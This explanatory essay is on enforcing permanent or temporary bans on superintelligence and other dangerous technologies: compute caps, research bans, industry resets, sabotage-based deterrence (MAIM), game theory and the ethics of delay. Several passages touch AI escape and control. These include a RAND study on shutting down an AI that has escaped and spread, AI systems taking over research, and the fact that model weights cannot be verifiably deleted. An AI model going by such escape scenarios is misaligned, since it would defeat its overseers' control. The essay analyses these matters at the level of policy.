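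*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives another reason to expect a slowdown. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. But that computing power includes what researchers use for experiments, and the draft limits the size of each training run, not the number of runs. The model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up progress by taking over the research.

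### Banning the research

Because a cap alone would wear away, the draft also bans research that would help people get round it. The ban covers:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI
- ways to spread one training run across many small sites
- more efficient AI chips
- better ways to manufacture them

Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue.

Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people know the basics, and some could become experts while the ban was in force.

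If the ban cut progress by nine-tenths, measured on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would improve 1.26-fold a year instead of tenfold. The upper cap would then last 20 years instead of two, and the lower cap 40 years instead of four. For the lower cap to last a century, efficiency could improve by at most about 10 per cent a year. For a thousand years, the limit would be just under 1 per cent.

A single discovery could still undo much of this. One study estimated that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient. If efficiency were otherwise improving 1.26-fold a year, another discovery that large would shorten the time either cap could hold by more than eight years.

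Large secret projects need many people and chips, so intelligence agencies would probably notice them. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might find an entirely different way to build AI. Inspectors can't interview everyone who might discover such a method, and a ban on publishing would make it harder to find out who had succeeded.

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He expects these restrictions to work much less well if AI systems can do the research, because a secret project could then operate without most of the people inspectors would be watching. He classifies chip smuggling as difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

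### What would be left after a reset?

Governments could also try to set AI back by destroying what developers need to build it. Some of those things would be much easier to replace than others.

| What people need | Would it survive? | How long might it take to replace? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their suppliers | Probably not, since they are few and easy to find | A decade or more |
| AI chips | Some would, especially in small or smuggled stocks | Probably years, if the factories had gone too |
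| Published methods | Almost certainly | No time, because copies are everywhere |
| Trained models | Almost certainly, if anyone had released them | Weeks or months, if the chips survived |

The factories would take longest to replace. Scher and colleagues thought that if the whole chip industry were shut down, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for AI. Barnett points out that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature. Much of the skill is also tacit knowledge held in a small number of companies. Survivors could use the chips they had saved, but AI chips typically last only a few years.

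Trained models are the hardest thing to get rid of. The numbers that make up a top open model take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because even a government that had destroyed every copy couldn't prove it to its rivals. A model that could do AI research would also preserve some of the skill that a society normally loses when its experts retire.

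A RAND study examined drastic ways to shut down a dangerous AI that had escaped and spread. Barnett warns that even the most extreme options might fail. They would also do enormous harm to people who depend on computers.

After a complete collapse of civilisation, printed textbooks would probably outlast every AI model if industry took centuries to return, as most of Rodriguez's estimates imply. Hard drives usually fail within decades, and nobody could read them without working computers.

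If an enforcer destroyed only the chip industry, it might have to do so again about once a decade, and each reset would achieve less if people kept improving their training methods. If those methods became ten times more efficient each year, then after four years 16 H100s could match a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a week, so a group with a few old chips would no longer need chip factories.

### Deterrence by sabotage

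Rival powers might hold AI back without a treaty by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

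Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to stop it. They might start by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this already exists, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they suggest that states agree on how such a conflict would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

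Repeated suppression normally needs an authority stronger than everyone else. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need only two or more rivals that could each damage the others' projects, and each would have a strong motive to watch the others. The threat might also persuade countries to accept inspections, since proving that they were obeying the limits would make an attack less likely.

Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state relying on MAIM would have to strike before its rival succeeded, without knowing how close the rival was. David Abecassis, who also helped write the draft treaty, argued in 2025 that the threat would be credible only if states agreed on clearer limits well short of superintelligence.

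*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why those limits would be hard to police. States can count planes and missiles, but they can't easily count AI systems or measure what those systems can do. Two governments might disagree about who was ahead, and fear of falling behind could make them quick to attack in a crisis.

The time available for sabotage could be very short. At half their top speed, 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A rival would probably see the data centre being built long before that, but it would also see many data centres doing harmless work. It would have to rely on what it thought was happening inside the data centre when deciding whether to bomb a country that might have nuclear weapons.

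Sabotage also becomes harder as training becomes more efficient. MAIM works best when a project needs a huge site that can't move and uses as much electricity as a small city. A project that needed only a few chips could be almost anywhere. Bombing a data centre after training had finished would destroy the chips but might miss copies of the model stored elsewhere.

Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to carry out such attacks, but argues that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI projects would probably be frightened enough to stop other people's. This is plausible soon after an agreement, but less convincing decades later, when the leaders in power might never have seen a dangerous AI.

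### Would rival states agree to stop?

Many opponents of a moratorium argue that each country is better off racing, whatever its rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that whether this is true depends on how bad leaders think it would be to lose control of a superintelligence.

In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both sides. Winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from losing control is *C*. A state that loses a safe race gets 1 − *W*, so the winner takes everything when *W* is 1. Uncertainty about the technology is σ, and a higher σ makes a lead less decisive.

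If the two states are equally capable and one of them pauses, the other should pause too when

***C* ≥ (*W* / 0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1**

If one races, the other should still pause when

***C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.3) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1**

If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. If leaders think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the benefits, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

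A moratorium can therefore be in both countries' interests even if neither cares about the other. Anyone who thought superintelligence might kill everyone would probably put *C* far above 8.9. The main disagreement is then about how dangerous superintelligence is, because people who think a catastrophe would be mild or very unlikely have little reason to stop.

A large lead can make an agreement harder. Suppose one state would have a 73 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice. With the same settings as before, the leader should join a mutual pause when *C* is above about 0.4, but the weaker state should join only when it is above about 2.8. The weaker state gains more from racing against a rival that has stopped, so it must fear a catastrophe more to agree to pause.

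Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They point to warnings from leading researchers, polls in which most Americans support limits, and government initiatives in 2023 and 2024. But political concern can also fall quickly. President Trump revoked one of those initiatives, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which would make an agreement easier if American leaders believed it.

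In the model, two states choose only once, but they would have to keep making the same choice for a ceiling to last. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Cheaper training would add competitors, because countries and companies that can't afford to compete today could join the race.

Barnett's paper is about a different obstacle, which is that governments may no longer be able to stop by the time they want to. A frightening accident could make leaders much more willing to sign a treaty, but it might come after chips had spread, training had become cheap and people had copied dangerous models. He doesn't expect a clear warning before it is too late, so he recommends that governments start tracking chips and keep chip-making in a few places now, while those steps are still fairly cheap, even if they haven't decided whether to stop.

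## Would a permanent ceiling be worse than the danger it prevents?

Whether a permanent ceiling would be worse depends mostly on what else the forbidden technology could do. People would lose very little from a permanent ban on mirror bacteria, but a permanent ban on superintelligence might deprive them of cures for most diseases. A permanent ceiling on technology in general would eventually doom humanity. A delay is much easier to justify, but an authority strong enough to enforce one might never agree to end it.

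### When survival counts as a catastrophe

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He included lasting plateaus and endless cycles of collapse because either would permanently destroy most of what humanity could have become.

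A broad, permanent ceiling would clearly count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but a narrow one might not. Bostrom measures technological maturity by productivity and control over nature, and a civilisation could probably reach it without nuclear bombs. It is much less clear that a civilisation could reach it without machines smarter than people.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) also counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is stuck for ever in a terrible form. Ord sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Some people may force a dystopia on everyone else, as a tyrannical enforcing authority would. Or most people may want it, perhaps because they have made a moral mistake. Ord's examples of this second kind include a world that gives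 up technological progress completely, which natural disasters would eventually destroy.

A dystopia may also be one that nobody wants. For example, every government might come to regret a ban but keep it because each feared what its rivals would build if the ban ended.

Whether a comfortable, peaceful world under a ceiling would be a dystopia depends on the definition. Ord defines a dystopia as having "little or no value", which doesn't describe such a world. The EA Forum's entry on the subject defines it as a civilisation "devoid of most value", which could include a pleasant world that had only a small fraction of the value it might have had.

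### Lives that never happen

Much of the case against stagnation assumes that adding happy lives makes the world better. This follows from the total view in population ethics, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. Preventing trillions of happy lives is then an enormous loss, even though nobody experiences it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing.

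Bostrom estimated in a 2013 paper that if Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, there would be about 10^16 more lives of a hundred years each. Suppose a civilisation under a ceiling has ten billion people at a time but lasts only a million years, because it can't protect itself from natural disasters. It would have 10^14 lives, or 1 per cent as many. If all these lives were equally good, the total view would favour lifting the ceiling even at a 98 per cent risk of immediate extinction, since a 2 per cent chance of 10^16 lives is worth twice as much as a certain 10^14.

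Many people would see that as a reason to doubt the total view. H.F., writing on a forum for effective altruists, asked why people can't accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter machines seriously. In the future H.F. described, people remain the dominant species for more than 10,000 years and everyone dies within about a century of being born. H.F. later decided that permanently stalling technology wasn't realistic, which is a doubt about whether it could be done, not whether it would be good.

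Delays matter much less on the total view. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because so much of the future would remain. That calculation leaves out the chance that something else destroys civilisation during the delay.

### Would a ban need a police state?

Some opponents of a long pause in AI think enforcing it could itself cause an existential catastrophe. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that the global governance required would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*, thinks an indefinite pause would probably fail in the long run without a worldwide police state. They worry that research would move to countries with weaker rules, and that better methods would eventually let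 people build AGI on a personal computer.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that governments couldn't force a powerful country to comply with a pause, and that a pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concludes that giving a global government such powers would probably increase existential risk overall.

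AI Impacts replies that AI could stall for mundane reasons, as nuclear power did in the United States. No reactor started there after 1978 was finished until 2023. Someone told this in 1978 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state, but the cause was regulation that made new reactors too expensive, while other industries went on growing.

But regulators didn't have to stop nuclear power everywhere. China could build reactors without undoing American policy, and an illegal reactor wouldn't have ended the world. The example shows that ordinary regulation can hold an industry back for decades, but not that it can stop every attempt.

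AI Impacts also admits that most of its evidence is about pauses of roughly 50 years. Matthew Barnett thinks existing institutions might manage a pause that long for AI, but that a 1,000-year pause would take something more drastic. AI Impacts doubts that a police state would last that long. In its view, an institution survives by convincing each new generation that it is worth keeping, and a police state will decay if even its elite stops believing in it. This is a good reason not to rely on force alone, but it leaves open what an authority should do about the people it fails to convince.

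Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reply differently in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. They argue that a ban needn't intrude on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do, because building a leading AI model takes a huge number of specialised chips. They would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so the enforcers couldn't exempt themselves.

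Their argument has a time limit, because they accept that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if chips and methods keep improving. The ban therefore also has to stop the research behind those improvements, as the draft AI treaty would. Otherwise governments would eventually have to choose between searching laptops and giving up the ceiling.

The risk of tyranny also has to be weighed against the risk that the ban removes. If a ban cuts the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by 2, it is worth having unless tyranny is more than five times as bad as extinction. People who think life under such a regime would still be worth living will accept that trade easily, but those who think it would be full of lives worse than no life at all might not.

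Leaving AI unrestrained also carries a risk of tyranny. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries that international restraint could concentrate power in one country or coalition. He points out that unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a company or government.

### What waiting costs people now alive

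Even people who don't care about future generations might object to a permanent ceiling. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

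He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If building it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases average life expectancy when

**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

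That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it counts against a permanent ceiling but not against a delay. Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. His formula implies that people now alive do best if developers launch once the remaining risk is down to

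**(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)**

With his lifespans, *m*₀ is 0.025 and *m*₁ about 0.0007, which gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% of its value a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves quickly, and can be pointless if safety improves very slowly, because the deaths during the wait outweigh the safety gained. In more elaborate versions of this analysis, Bostrom often finds that the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers could learn most during that pause because they would have the real system to study.

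Waiting is worse for people who are old, sick or very poor. They have less to lose from a gamble than young, healthy people do, and less time to wait for better odds.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom responded to a similar complaint by saying he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth examining separately.

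Carlsmith thinks leaving out future people is a glaring moral omission, but also finds that many delays pass a test close to Bostrom's. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects safety research to achieve a reduction of that size each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

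A ceiling does less harm to people alive today if it doesn't hold back medicine. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that other research would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to live to see it. This argument hardly applies to a ban on nuclear weapons, because nobody expects such a ban to delay medical cures.

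### Waiting for the asteroid

A civilisation under a ceiling also has to survive everything else that might destroy it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2022 that either people make AGI go well "or we wait for the asteroid to hit". AI Impacts replies that the wait would be long, because Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about one in a million per century.

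Ord estimates the total risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century, mostly from supervolcanoes. At that rate, the cumulative risk would take about 105,000 years to reach 10 per cent. At Carlsmith's rate for dangers other than AI, such as engineered germs and nuclear war, it would take only 105 years. So for a ceiling meant to last a few centuries, it matters most whether the forbidden technology would have protected people from one another.

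A permanent ceiling could be worse than the danger it prevents if the banned technology would have reduced other dangers, as superintelligence might. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a few per cent risk from AI. But nobody knows how large the other dangers are. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that without AI there is at least an even chance that people "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century, while AI Impacts thinks the problems he lists pose a much smaller risk. The answer might also differ between technologies, since advanced AI could help attackers make germs as well as help defenders stop them.

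Over much longer periods, natural dangers matter more. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, so a ceiling that permanently kept people from settling elsewhere would guarantee their extinction. Asteroids are also a danger, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed one's orbit by crashing into it. That kind of protection would still be possible under a narrow ceiling, such as a ban on superintelligence or nuclear weapons, but not under one low enough to rule out spaceflight.

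### A ceiling with a way out

A temporary ceiling doesn't require as reliable an authority as a permanent one. If there is one attempt a decade, an authority that misses 2 per cent of attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of holding the ceiling for 50 years. To have the same chance over 1,000 years, it could miss only 0.1 per cent of attempts.

But lifting a ceiling safely takes abilities that a permanent ban doesn't need. Someone has to keep studying how to make the technology safe, which may also teach people how to build it. Someone also has to judge when it is safe enough. Carlsmith thinks a neutral regulator could do this within one country, where a company could show it secret methods. It would be much harder between rivals, because the United States would expect its secrets to leak from any international body that employed Chinese inspectors. An authority that never meant to lift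 the ban could avoid this problem by refusing every request.

A ceiling could end on a set date or once a condition is met. The date may arrive while the technology is still dangerous, and a condition can be so strict that nobody ever meets it. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no time limit, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

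Some temporary bans have been lifted, while others have become permanent. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Early the next year they met at Asilomar, in California, and worked out safety rules that let most of the work resume. In March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, Germany ordered its seven oldest nuclear reactors shut down for three months. None of them restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. The accident had revived an earlier German government's plan to abandon nuclear power.

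Bostrom describes how a pause on AI could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. When the launch date came, people might decide "not today". Leaders who were neither very old nor very ill might prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors would have the same reason to delay.

Competition limits how long a single company's pause can last, because the pause ends once a rival catches up. A tightly enforced worldwide ban has no such limit. The more reliably an authority prevents breaches, therefore, the more likely it is to turn a delay into a permanent ceiling. The authority would also have a reason to keep the ban, since lifting it would remove the justification for its powers.

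Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and using sunset clauses, which end the authority's powers on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. Under a sunset clause, people have to argue for the ceiling again rather than let it continue by default, but a careless generation could also end it by doing nothing.

The moral case for a permanent ceiling also differs from the case for a delay. With a delay, people give up some benefits so that their successors can have them more safely. A permanent ceiling also denies those benefits to the successors, who have no say in it. People can correct a mistaken delay by building the technology later, though too late for those who died waiting, whereas a mistaken release may leave nobody to correct it. That favours waiting while the danger is unclear, provided that people can actually reverse the decision later.

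### Living under repeated resets

Limiting an industry before it crosses a threshold might protect the world as well as destroying the industry afterwards would, but destruction would be much harder on the people living through it. Roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic fertiliser. A reset that wrecked the chemical industry, or the power and transport it relies on, could cause a famine larger than any in history.

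If each reset killed 15 per cent of a population of 8 billion, just enough to count as devastation in Bostrom's terms, seven resets would kill 8.4 billion people, about as many as are alive today. With a reset every 300 years, that would take 2,100 years. A supporter of the total view might accept this, because the survivors would have descendants and extinction would leave none, but the people who starved would have been sacrificed for people born after their deaths.

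A smaller reset would do less harm. Destroying a few chip factories would mean fewer jobs, less money and fewer computers, but farms and hospitals could mostly keep going. Smaller resets would also have to happen more often, because there would be less to rebuild each time.

The harm a ceiling did would depend largely on whether people knew about it. If the authority announced which line would trigger a reset, a society could stop short of it and keep everything it had built, but rebels would also know what to aim for. If the authority kept the ceiling secret, people would work for generations towards a disaster they had no chance to avoid. They might blame a neighbouring country for it and start a war.

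People who expected a reset within their lifetimes would have less reason to build anything that took decades to become useful, and more reason to attack the authority before it acted. Quiet prevention, such as blocking the sale of a key machine, would spare them the destruction. But if they never learned that someone was holding them back, they couldn't object or point out that the danger had passed.

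Resets are also hard to combine with a temporary ceiling. A delay is useful only if people spend it learning to handle the technology safely, and a large reset would destroy many of the laboratories and scatter the researchers doing that work. If researchers had to start again after every collapse, they might never finish.
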